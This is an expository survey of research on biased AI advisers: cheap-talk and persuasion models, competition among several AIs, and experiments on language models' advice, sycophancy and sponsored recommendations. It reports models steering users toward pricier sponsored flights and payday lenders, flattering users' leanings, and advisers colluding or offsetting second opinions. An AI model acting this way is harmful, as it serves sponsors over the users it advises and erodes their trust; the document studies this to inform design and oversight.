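Only the rankings in this test come from real people. Song and colleagues gave each person's favourite a value of 4, the second choice 3, and so on down to 0. They simulated people's mistakes with the Mallows model because they knew of no data that separate differences in tastes from errors in reporting them. Nobody chose from a shorter menu, so the test can measure how much real tastes conflict but not how well such a menu would work.

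One paper compared a menu with the highest average payoff, a menu that helped the most people, and a menu of the top three items in the most common ranking. At most levels of accuracy, the highest-payoff menu helped far fewer people than the other two. The menu based on the most common ranking did fairly well on both average payoff and the number of people helped, even though fewer than 3% of the group held that exact ranking.

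Once people chose accurately enough, each of the three menus helped a smaller share of them as their accuracy rose further. That share must eventually fall to zero, because someone who never makes a mistake already picks her favourite from the full list. A shorter menu cannot improve her choice and may leave her favourite out.

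## Consulting several AIs that want different things

A doctor who doubts one model's advice can ask another. If both know the relevant facts and both are biased, the second opinion may let her learn everything they know, or it may add nothing to the first. The result depends largely on whether the biases point the same way and whether each AI takes the other into account.

### Two advisers on one question

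In the running example, an AI with a bias of 0.1 tells her only whether the state is above or below 0.3, and one with a bias of 0.2 tells her only whether the state is above or below 0.1. If each advises as though it were her only adviser, their combined answers place the state in one of three intervals. Her loss is then 0.029, compared with 0.031 if she consults only the less biased AI. If the second AI instead wants a dose 0.1 too low, its dividing line is at 0.7, and her loss falls to 0.010.

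*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers two advisers who know about each other. Both see the state exactly, and they speak in turn, so the second hears the first. If both are biased in the same direction, the person deciding gains nothing from the more biased one. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, her loss is again 0.031, because each interval must still be at least 0.4 longer than the one before, and only two such intervals fit. If the increase were smaller, both advisers would prefer the higher dose in states just below the boundary, so the first could overstate and the second would go along with it.

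An AI with the opposite bias would not go along. Krishna and Morgan prove that consulting two advisers with opposite biases is better than consulting either one, though the decision-maker still doesn't learn the state in every case. Their 1999 working paper adds that she can learn it exactly over part of the range even if neither adviser alone would tell her anything. If both advisers are extremists, however, consulting both is as useless as consulting one. The published version of *A Model of Expertise* finds that a longer debate, in which the advisers can rebut each other, may reveal the full truth.

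Most people ask two AIs in separate windows, so neither sees the other's answer. Suppose both want too high a dose, and the doctor always follows the lower of their two reports. If one AI is honest, the other can't gain by lying, because overstating changes nothing and understating lowers a dose it already finds too low. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because if both add 0.1 to their reports, the dose rises by 0.1 and both are better off.

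The best pair of advisers is different if she has to hand the decision to one of them. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that in that case a second adviser can help even if it is more biased than the first, and that she should prefer two advisers with equal biases to two with opposite biases.

### Several questions at once

Now suppose the doctor has to set both a dose and the length of the treatment. One AI wants the dose to be 0.4 too high but agrees with her about the length. The other wants the treatment to be 0.4 too long but agrees with her about the dose. With a bias of 0.4, neither AI could tell her anything believable about the quantity on which it disagrees with her. But if she asks the first AI only about the length and the second only about the dose, neither has any reason to lie, and she reaches the first best.

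Battaglini (2002) proves in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that with more than one adviser and more than one dimension, full revelation is possible in nearly all cases, however large the conflict. With squared losses, each AI's bias can be drawn as an arrow from her ideal action to the AI's. On the line through her ideal action at a right angle to this arrow, the point closest to the AI's ideal is her own ideal. So if she lets each AI move her action only along its own line, each moves it to the point she wants. If the two lines cross, moves along them can be combined to reach any combination of dose and length.

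The lines don't cross if both arrows point the same way. An earlier version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* therefore requires the advisers' ideal points to be linearly independent when losses are squared and reports are simultaneous. For two advisers, this means that neither arrow is a multiple of the other.

The method also requires her to ignore part of what she hears. Suppose patients who need longer treatment usually need a higher dose too, and the AI she asks about the dose sometimes makes mistakes. She will want to use the other AI's report on the length of treatment to correct the dose. But that AI wants a high dose, so it then has a reason to exaggerate the length.

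### Two AIs with published rules

In 2017, Gentzkow and Kamenica extended their work on persuasion to several advisers. As Collina and colleagues explain, full disclosure is then an equilibrium whenever the advisers can disclose everything. If two AIs both reveal the state, neither can hide it by changing its own disclosure rule.

There may be other equilibria, though. Take again the 100 patients of whom 30 need a drug, and suppose both AIs want the doctor to say yes. One recommends the drug for 60 patients, the most for which she will follow its advice, and the other tells her nothing. The silent AI could give her more information, but no information can get her to say yes more than 60 times, so it has no reason to speak. She is right about 70 patients, the same number as she would be without any AI. Both AIs prefer this to full disclosure, which would get them only 30 yeses.

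If the second AI wants her to say no, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, provided that each AI can adapt what it reveals to what the other has told her. Suppose she says no to some patients while still unsure whether they need the drug. The AI that wants a yes can then split those patients into a group that certainly doesn't need the drug and a group just likely enough to need it that she says yes. If she says yes while unsure, the other AI can get her to refuse some of those patients in the same way.

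According to Yachbes and Tardos, Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper identifies conditions under which competition between advisers is at least as informative as collusion. Collina and colleagues cite a proof by Ravindran and Cui that when advisers have exactly opposite aims, all equilibria reveal everything. This result can apply only if the human has a different best action in every state. It can't apply to a doctor with many kinds of patient and few drugs, because some kinds of patient will share the same best drug.

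### When the AIs' aims average out to the human's

Collina and colleagues replace exact opposition with a condition they call *market alignment*. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the human's utility from action *a* in state *s*, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the utilities of *k* AIs, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The market is aligned up to an error ε if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

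|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *s*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *s*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *s*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. No single AI has to be close to her, and she doesn't have to know the weights.

In the drug example, the utility of each drugmaker's model is the doctor's utility plus a bonus if she prescribes that maker's drug. The table shows this for one patient and three drugs, with a bonus of 0.3.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
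|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model from A's maker | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model from B's maker | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Model from C's maker | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average of the models | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The model from B's maker prefers the wrong drug. But every prescription earns exactly one maker the bonus, so the average is 0.1 above the doctor's utility for every drug. With *c* = −0.1, the error is zero. This also works with unequal bonuses if the average is weighted. For bonuses of 0.3 and 0.1, weights of ¼ and ¾ add 0.075 to each drug's average.

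In the running example, two AIs with biases of 0.1 and −0.1 satisfy the condition exactly, because the average of their losses is the human's loss plus 0.01. AIs with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 don't satisfy it, because any weighted average of those biases is at least 0.1. Like Krishna and Morgan's results, the condition distinguishes biases in opposite directions from biases in the same direction.

### Why competition helps

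Collina and colleagues compare the result a user gets from consulting several AIs with the result she would get from one AI that shared her aims exactly. They make the disputed assumption that each AI commits to a conversation rule the user knows.

Their first theorem assumes that such an aligned AI could lead her to her best action, given everything she and the AIs know. In every equilibrium she then gets at least as much as she would from the aligned AI, minus 2ε. For the proof, take any equilibrium and let one AI switch to the aligned AI's rule. She learns her best action and takes it, and the result is the same whichever AI switched. In an equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so each AI's utility is at least as high as it would be after the switch. Multiply these inequalities by the market weights and add them up. The weighted sum of the AIs' utilities is her own utility up to the constant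 *c* and an error of at most ε on each side, so

her utility in equilibrium ≥ her utility with the aligned AI − 2ε.

In the drug example, replacing a wrong prescription with the right one moves a bonus from one drug maker to another, and all the models value the patient's gain. So if the doctor were making mistakes, at least one model would do better by telling her the truth. This result holds in every equilibrium, unlike full disclosure by two AIs that both want a yes.

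An aligned AI might be able to give her only a good estimate of how useful each action is. That can spoil the argument. If two actions are almost equally good for her, a tiny change in her estimates can switch her from one to the other, and the AIs may care a great deal which she takes. Collina and colleagues therefore assume a user who honestly reports her estimates in every round of conversation and then chooses with some noise, picking each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated utility). Small changes in the estimates then have only small effects on what she does, and the noise lowers her utility by at most ln(number of actions)/λ.

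If she and the AI talk honestly, they will come to agree, but they can do so without learning what the other knows. Suppose each knows a different digit, either 0 or 1, and the right action depends on whether the digits match. Both start out thinking the chance of a match is 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing. The second theorem therefore assumes that their information is *substitutable*, meaning roughly that hers adds less once she has the AI's. The two flags for a rare disease in an earlier example don't meet this assumption, because each was worth little without the other.

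If the condition holds, she gets close to the first best, but the guarantee becomes strong only after an enormous number of rounds. With ten actions, the terms in the formula other than 2ε fall to a total of 0.1 only after more than 10³¹ rounds. Actual conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

The third theorem needs neither condition on what an aligned AI could convey. The user, or her employer, evaluates all the AIs and chooses the one that serves her best, and she uses only that one. Her utility in equilibrium is again at most 2ε below what an aligned AI would give her. If it were any lower, any provider could win her business by offering the aligned AI's rule. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, and adding up their utilities as before leads to a contradiction.

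The providers in this game care only about what the doctor ends up doing, not about being chosen for its own sake, so a drug maker's model still gets its bonus if she prescribes the drug on a rival's advice. Of the three theorems, the third seems closest to how a hospital buys software. Like any published rule, it works only if the tests are reliable and doctors get the tested version.

### Why several opinions are not enough

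In the appendix, Collina and colleagues show that a user can consult AIs whose utilities add up to hers and still gain nothing. In their example, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge scores 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor's AI receives the judge's score if she convicts, a defence lawyer's AI receives it if she acquits, and each receives nothing otherwise, so their utilities add up to hers.

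Suppose each AI chooses its rule as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor's AI says nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer's AI says "innocent" for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones, so that half of those it calls innocent really are. This leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting that group, and she acquits when indifferent. She scores 5/3 on average, the same as she would without either AI, while full information would give her 2.

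If the prosecutor's AI takes the second AI into account, silence is no longer its best rule. Revealing the truth would get all the guilty defendants convicted instead of half, and would raise its average score from 2/3 to 4/3. The judge benefits from the second AI only if the prosecutor's AI responds to it.

That weakens the case for simply consulting a second AI. A model designed for users who consult nothing else may follow a rule like the silent prosecutor's. Two such models can still help, as in the running example with opposite biases, but they are not guaranteed to.

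### How close combinations of models come to people

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of models can match a user better than the best single model. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS data set as "an everyday person with common sense", and treated these scores as the user's utility. The same model then scored the scenarios again under 100 rephrasings of that instruction. The best combination of all 100 sets of scores, using non-negative weights, had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single set.

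For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the target was the average rating by real viewers. The best combination reduced the squared error by about 75%. An unweighted average did worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. The best combinations gave a positive weight to only about 18 of the 100 versions for ETHICS and about 26 for MovieLens.

They also used American opinion surveys, treating individual respondents as the users and nine language models as the AIs. For 50 people in each of four surveys, they fitted the weights on some questions and tested them on others. The best non-negative combination of models was consistently closer to the respondents than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

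These results support the condition less than they appear to from the percentages. A 52% reduction in squared error reduces the typical error by only 31%, and a 75% reduction halves it. The theorems also depend on the largest error over all actions and states, which can stay large when the average error falls. In the main ETHICS test, one model played both the "user" and the "AIs", following nearly the same instruction. Collina and colleagues repeated the tests with six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst, and found a similar pattern. The surveys are the most convincing test because they involve real people and real differences between models.

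Another set of experiments simulated the game in which the user picks one provider. Each AI first announces the rule it likes best. The AIs she hasn't picked then take turns making new offers, and an offer succeeds only if it is better for both her and the AI that makes it.

In one of the paper's invented examples, there are three states. Each has its own best action, worth 0.92 to the user, and a safe action is worth 0.78 to her in every state. Each of the first three AIs prefers the best action in one state and the safe action in the other two. If the states are equally likely, the first AI's favourite rule gives the user 0.83 on average. A second AI can get her to switch by offering a rule that keeps the best action in the first state and adds the best action in a second, which raises her average to 0.87. The third AI does the same for the remaining state, raising her average to 0.92.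 She then gets the best action in every state, even though the three AIs' average utility is higher for the safe action. Market alignment is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

In all the simulations, she got at least as much as the theorem guarantees. In some she got exactly that, so in general the bound can't be improved. Most of the groups gained a good deal when a second AI joined the first. The games were small, with five or six AIs, no private information on her side and a single message, so the researchers could search for the worst equilibrium by computer.

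### Biases that all the providers share

Weights can't cancel a bias that every AI has. Suppose the patient in the drug example could also go without any drug, and this is best for her, with a utility of 0.75. No company earns a bonus from this option. The models' average utility is 0.75 for no drug and 0.8 for drug A, so the market favours prescribing on average. The best choice of *c* leaves an ε of 0.05, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.1.

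This error shrinks as more makers with their own drugs join, if the bonuses stay the same. It doesn't shrink if each model favours every drug over no drug, for example because they all learned from industry-funded studies. The models would then agree with one another, and the doctor might take their agreement as evidence.

If each model's objective differs from the user's at random, as Collina and colleagues suggest, the differences may cancel out. By their formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 models are enough for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. This is far more than the number of major providers, although fewer models may be enough in practice. The argument also requires the differences to be independent, with a mean of zero. Models trained on similar text with similar methods may differ from the user in the same direction, and adding more of them then makes the average more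 stable but no closer to what the user wants.

### Collusion and finding an equilibrium

The proofs cover only what one AI gains by changing its rule alone, so they don't rule out several AIs changing theirs together. The danger is greatest when the AIs have similar biases. Two AIs that both want a yes may disclose everything only because neither can gain by acting alone. If they coordinate, they can raise the number of yeses from 30 to 60.

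With exact market alignment, collusion is less of a threat. Full disclosure gives the user her highest possible utility, which is also the highest possible weighted average of the AIs' utilities, so no agreement can make every AI with a positive weight better off than full disclosure does. Payments between companies can change this. If the makers with bonuses of 0.3 and 0.1 agreed to maximise their combined payoff and share it, they would act like one AI that values the first drug, relative to the second, 0.1 more than the doctor does.

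The theorems also assume that the AIs reach an equilibrium, without showing how. Yachbes and Tardos report that Hossain and colleagues proved in 2024 that even finding one adviser's best response to the others is NP-hard. Finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it. These results concern the hardest cases, and simple ones like the drug example are easy to solve. But a developer that adjusts a model by trial and error may not reach an equilibrium, and even a single biased adviser that learns from reward can cycle instead of settling. Collina and colleagues list the equilibrium assumption as a limit of their analysis, along with the assumption that the user interprets every model correctly.

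### An adviser who may have a rival

An adviser can also try to cancel out a second AI's advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser whose client may check the advice with her own AI assistant. The adviser can predict what the assistant will recommend, perhaps by asking the same model, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it, which she does with probability *p*.

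The client takes a weighted average of her own estimate and whatever recommendations she has, without considering why the adviser recommends what it does. The *relative trust* *t* is the weight she gives her assistant divided by the combined weight she gives her own estimate and the adviser. The adviser wants her decision to be as close as possible to a target, which may be the right answer or something that suits the adviser better.

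Suppose a hospital's system wants a doctor to choose a dose of 0.6, while her own estimate and her assistant's recommendation are both 0.5. She weighs her own estimate and the system's advice equally, and when she consults the assistant, she gives it as much weight as both together, so *t* is 1. The system recommends 0.7 if she never consults the assistant and 0.9 if she always does. In both cases she chooses 0.6, the dose the system wants.

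If she consults the assistant half the time, no single recommendation works in both cases. The best compromise is 0.74, which leads her to 0.62 without the assistant and 0.56 with it. The system's expected loss, measured from its own target, is then 0.0010. In general this loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)*t*² / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*] × (target − assistant's recommendation)².

The loss rises from zero at *p* = 0 and falls back to zero at *p* = 1, because the adviser is hurt by uncertainty about the second opinion, not by the opinion itself. It peaks at *p* = 1 − 1/(*t* + 2), which is two thirds in this example. The loss also grows with the client's relative trust in the assistant, because greater trust moves the two ideal recommendations further apart.

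This can be bad for the client. Suppose the right dose is 0.5, her assistant is correct, and the hospital's system has a bias of 0.1. If she always consults the assistant, she still ends up at 0.6, as if she had never asked it. If only half of all doctors consult it, those who do end up closer to the right dose, at 0.56, but the others end up at 0.62, which is further away than if nobody had an assistant. An honest second opinion fully protects her only if she also recognises that the first adviser has adjusted to it.

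An assistant's recommendations are harder to offset when they are less predictable. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the adviser can offset only the part of the recommendation it expects, and that the unexpected part causes it an extra loss.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online game in which 69 people forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications for a grant. The players received numerical advice labelled as coming from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When they saw advice from both AIs, they gave some weight to each and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. The game also tested a simple form of counteraction, which would have cancelled the personal AI's error exactly if people had weighted the two AIs equally and ignored their own guesses. It reduced the average error of the final forecasts but didn't eliminate it. When people had to type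 in a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice, some didn't try and others tried and failed, so an adviser who knows that a client wants a second opinion can't assume she got one.

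## Testing the predictions on language models and people

Researchers can run the dosing example as an experiment almost unchanged by giving a language model the state, the bias and both sides' payoffs, then asking it for a message. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this with eight models in 39,569 calls. Four of the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Each model advised on the same 200 states at five levels of bias and could send only one short message each time, without an explanation.

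To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the states into 20 equal bins. Their measure, *normalised mutual information*, is 1 if the message always identifies the right bin and 0 if it carries no information about the bin. The table compares the models' average with the most informative equilibrium. It leaves out Llama because 16% of its answers broke the required format.

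| Bias | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above zero they revealed more than any equilibrium allows, 1.8 times as much at the smallest bias and 4.5 times as much at the largest.

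### The truth plus the bias

The models reported the state plus their bias instead of dividing the range into intervals. If the state was 0.4 and the bias 0.12, the typical report was 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the sum of the state and the bias.

A human who knows the bias can subtract it and get the right dose. In the experiment, the listener was a statistical program that learned from other messages how to read each model's reports. At a bias of 0.12, the AI's median loss was 0.0163. The square of the bias, *b*², accounts for 0.0144 of this, so the human's loss would be about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium and 0.083 if she acted alone.

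The paper's title calls these advisers truthful, which seems too generous because their reports, though informative, were too high by the amount of the bias. The instructions made little difference. A third of these calls used a neutral prompt, a third used a prompt telling the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third used one telling it that accurate and honest communication was important. Since almost all reports at a bias of 0.01 included the bias, the models must have added it even with the honesty prompt.

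### Equilibrium play on request

In further calls, the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

The reasoning models may have recalled the formula for the intervals instead of working out the equilibrium, since the formula is standard and was probably in their training data. To check, the researchers repeated the test with two too many intervals, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2%, and GPT-5.5 mostly accepted the false number, with answers such as "Interval 9".

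The hint increased the AI's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. With a bias of 0.04, for example, an AI loses 0.0016 if it reveals the state and 0.0148 if it keeps to the equilibrium intervals. This happens because the listening program adjusts its reading to whatever rule the model follows, as if the model had published that rule in advance. Under those conditions, an AI with a constant bias does best by revealing everything. The experiment is therefore closer to the model of advice with commitment than to cheap talk, so it doesn't refute the cheap-talk prediction.

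The researchers almost missed the reasoning models' ability to find the intervals. Their original program took the first number in each message as the report, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. For GPT-5.5 at a bias of 0.01, the original program found two intervals and an information value of 0.17. The corrected program found six intervals and a value of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. A second fault had prevented the original program from counting more than two intervals in any data. The researchers now also check the wording of each message directly, without a statistical model. The first fault did not affect the main result, because the models sent plain numbers without the hint.

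### What a stated bias leaves out

In this test the prompt states the bias, and the model adds that number to its report. A sponsor's model would get its bias from training or hidden instructions, and nobody would tell the doctor how large it was. The statistical listener could correct for the bias because it had seen many pairs of messages and true states from the same model at the same bias, but a doctor rarely has such records.

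The models also had no reason to be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the same models would do if being vague helped them. A natural next test would use a listener who expects exaggeration and can't see through it perfectly.

Human advisers also reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments, including one by Cai and Wang from 2006, in which people gave less information as interests diverged, but still more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. So the models' departure from equilibrium is not unusual, though its size and regularity may be.

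### People expect the AI to choose as they would

The human has to know how an AI's choices differ from hers to discount its advice correctly or decide how much to delegate to it. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well people judge this difference. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine decisions about small sums of real money. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a user in the same situations. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the AI's average choice. Participants could read the chatbot's instructions but did not know that the model was GPT-4o.

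The table shows four of the problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a stranger out of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
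| Bet out of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what the AI chose. On a scale where 0 is the average human choice and 1 is the AI's choice, He and colleagues place the predictions between 0.08 and 0.20. This measure ignores direction, which makes the predictions look slightly better than they were. In the last problem in the table, people expected the AI to bet more than they bet themselves, but it bet far less.

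People also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more than others thought it would. The pattern also appeared in a problem participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. People who used AI often were no more accurate than the rest. In a second experiment, 300 other participants predicted people's choices instead of an AI's. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

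### How this distorts delegation

He and colleagues also model how such mistakes affect delegation, and their model applies to the running example. Suppose finding out the state herself would take the doctor too much effort. She can set the dose at ½, with a loss of 0.083, or give the AI full discretion. The AI has a bias of 0.4, but she notices only 15% of it, about the share measured in the experiment. She expects the AI to miss by 0.06 and cause a loss of only 0.0036, so she delegates. Her actual loss is 0.16, almost twice what it would have been without the AI.

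Reducing the AI's bias can even make her worse off. Suppose she notices only half of any bias. If the bias is 0.6, she thinks it is 0.3 and expects a loss of 0.09 from delegating, so she acts alone and loses 0.083. If the developer reduces the bias to 0.55, her expected loss from delegating falls to 0.076, so she delegates and loses 0.30.

Projecting her own tastes onto the AI has a similar effect. Suppose the AI gives the dose that is right for the average person, but her own ideal dose is always 0.4 higher, and she expects the AI to make up 40% of the difference. She expects a loss of 0.058, so she delegates, but her actual loss is 0.16. Someone whose ideal dose is 0.5 higher than average expects a loss of 0.09 from delegating, so she acts alone and loses only 0.083. The person with the more unusual preferences ends up better off because she expects delegating to be worse than acting alone.

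He and colleagues derive these losses from their theoretical model. The experiment shows that people misjudge the AI, but it doesn't show the consequences, because no participant handed the AI a decision. Newer models may also choose differently from GPT-4o. He and colleagues still expect people to project their own tastes onto newer models, because participants with different tastes made different predictions about the same AI, and at most one of those predictions can be right.

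Some evidence suggests that people hesitate to delegate for other reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation, and a choice of three AI advisers. The first recommended the option favoured by the person's values, as measured by a questionnaire, but gave reasons that didn't match those values. The second appealed to the person's main value but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons. When people chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the second adviser 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

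People were less willing to let any of the advisers act for them than to take advice. In hypothetical new tasks, they chose to use none of the advisers 12% of the time when the AI would only advise, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. Refusing to let the AI act would be a mistake in the original dosing example, where giving it full discretion is better than getting any informative advice. But in personal dilemmas the human usually has private information about what she wants, so keeping the decision may be better.

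### AIs that agree with the user

So far, the AI's bias has pointed in a fixed direction. An AI can also lean towards whatever the user already thinks, which is called *sycophancy*. Many researchers worry that this pushes people further in the direction they already leaned. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, giving to strangers, forecasting and estimating a tax bill.

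Each person faced ten of the decisions. For each one, she said which way she was leaning, then either decided at once or chatted with an AI for a few minutes first. The AI was GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, with one of two sets of instructions. One set imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot, and the other also told the AI to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

Even the ordinary version was sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's initial leaning. Yet it brought people's decisions closer together. Without a chat, the decisions of people with opposite initial leanings were about 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The chat reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The reduction was at least marginally statistically significant in 10 of the 30 decisions, and the gap clearly grew in only one, about how much to pay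 for coffee.

Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had wrongly predicted that a sycophantic AI would drive choices further apart.

The theory offers one explanation, which is that an objection from an AI that usually agrees with the user is stronger evidence than another argument on her side, just as an AI that leans towards high doses is most believable when it recommends a low one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may discount the agreement, and that the considerations on the other side are more likely to be new to them. They also found that the ordinary chat reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in decisions with a correct answer.

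Random error may explain part of the narrowing. In a yes-or-no decision, random mistakes alone bring two opposed groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty instead of their answers to the three yes-or-no decisions, the reduction was only 0.13. Also, when a decision has no correct answer, a choice nearer the middle is not necessarily better.

More sycophancy weakened the effect. With the stronger instructions, 77% of the AI's considerations supported the user, and the gap between the groups was about the same as without a chat. People became more certain of their decisions than after the ordinary chat, but the reduction in errors was, if anything, smaller. This seems more worrying than the effect on polarisation, because someone who is more certain has less reason to keep checking. But users found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable,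 so developers may have little to gain from making their models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary version was about as sycophantic as average.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people can trust an adviser more without being influenced more by it. In their experiment, 572 people took part as advisers or decision-makers. The decision-makers had to divide a possible prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The AI affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people rated it as much more trustworthy. But the average donations were £26 with the AI, £28 with a human adviser and £30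 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The AI had no stake in the decision and users said openly which way they were leaning, so the results are weak evidence about an AI that uses agreement to win trust and then promotes something else.

This experiment also shows how hard it is to measure a model's bias in advance. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. Tests without a back-and-forth conversation, such as the dosing test and the questions He and colleagues put to GPT-4o, may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would advise a real person.

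### Sponsored recommendations

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) used ten openly available models and two from OpenAI to repeat an earlier test by Wu and colleagues of an AI with a commercial interest. The model acts as an assistant for a travel site that has a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user who wants to fly to Mumbai has two options with similar schedules. The sponsored flight costs $1,200 to $1,500, and the other costs $500 to $700.

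The table shows how often each model recommended the sponsored flight in 100 attempts, with and without the user also asking for a comparison table. The last column comes from a separate test with payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest.

| Model | Sponsored flight | After request for a table | Payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 0% | 97% |
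| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Granite-4.0-micro | 48% | 8% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 44% | 0% | 100% |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | 34% | 1% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% | 0% | 93% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 0% | 79% |

On average, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time when GPT-4o classified their answers, and 65% and 71% of the time when two other models classified the same answers. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because the rates after the user's request stayed low with all three classifiers.

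A model that maximised the site's income would recommend the sponsored flight more often as the commission rose. GPT-3.5-turbo's recommendations hardly changed when the commission rose from 1% to 20%. But when the user's stated wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, it recommended the sponsored flight about 80 percentage points more often. It seems to have treated the sponsorship as a reason to favour the flight and the user's budget as a reason against it. A utility function that adds the user's interests to a bonus for the sponsor fits this behaviour only roughly, since the size of the commission made little difference.

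### What a user can do about it

The request in the third column is to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It reduced the open models' average rate of recommending the sponsored flight from 47% to 1%, and both OpenAI models stopped recommending it. A site-side instruction to serve only the customer worked less well, reducing GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

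The table may not account for most of the reduction, despite the paper's title. Telling the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without mentioning a table, reduced the open models' average to 2.4%. Telling it to disregard instructions to favour sponsors reduced the average to 3.7%, but asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left it at 20%. The user probably helped most by stating a simple goal when the prices were there to compare. A doctor who wants the best dose can't do the same, because she doesn't know the state that determines it.

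The payday-lender test gave a worse result. A user described being in financial distress, and the model was instructed to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders. Both OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender or a similar loan in all 100 attempts, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither user education nor price comparison would protect such a person, which leaves safety training as the remaining protection. They did not test whether asking for a table would help in this case, so it might.

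These rates may also be somewhat too high. The researchers counted every answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the model was warning against it. They read 30 answers and estimated that fewer than 2% were counted wrongly. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if it contained no errors, the true share could be as high as about 10%. The instruction was also stronger than in the flight test, where the site only had a sponsorship agreement.

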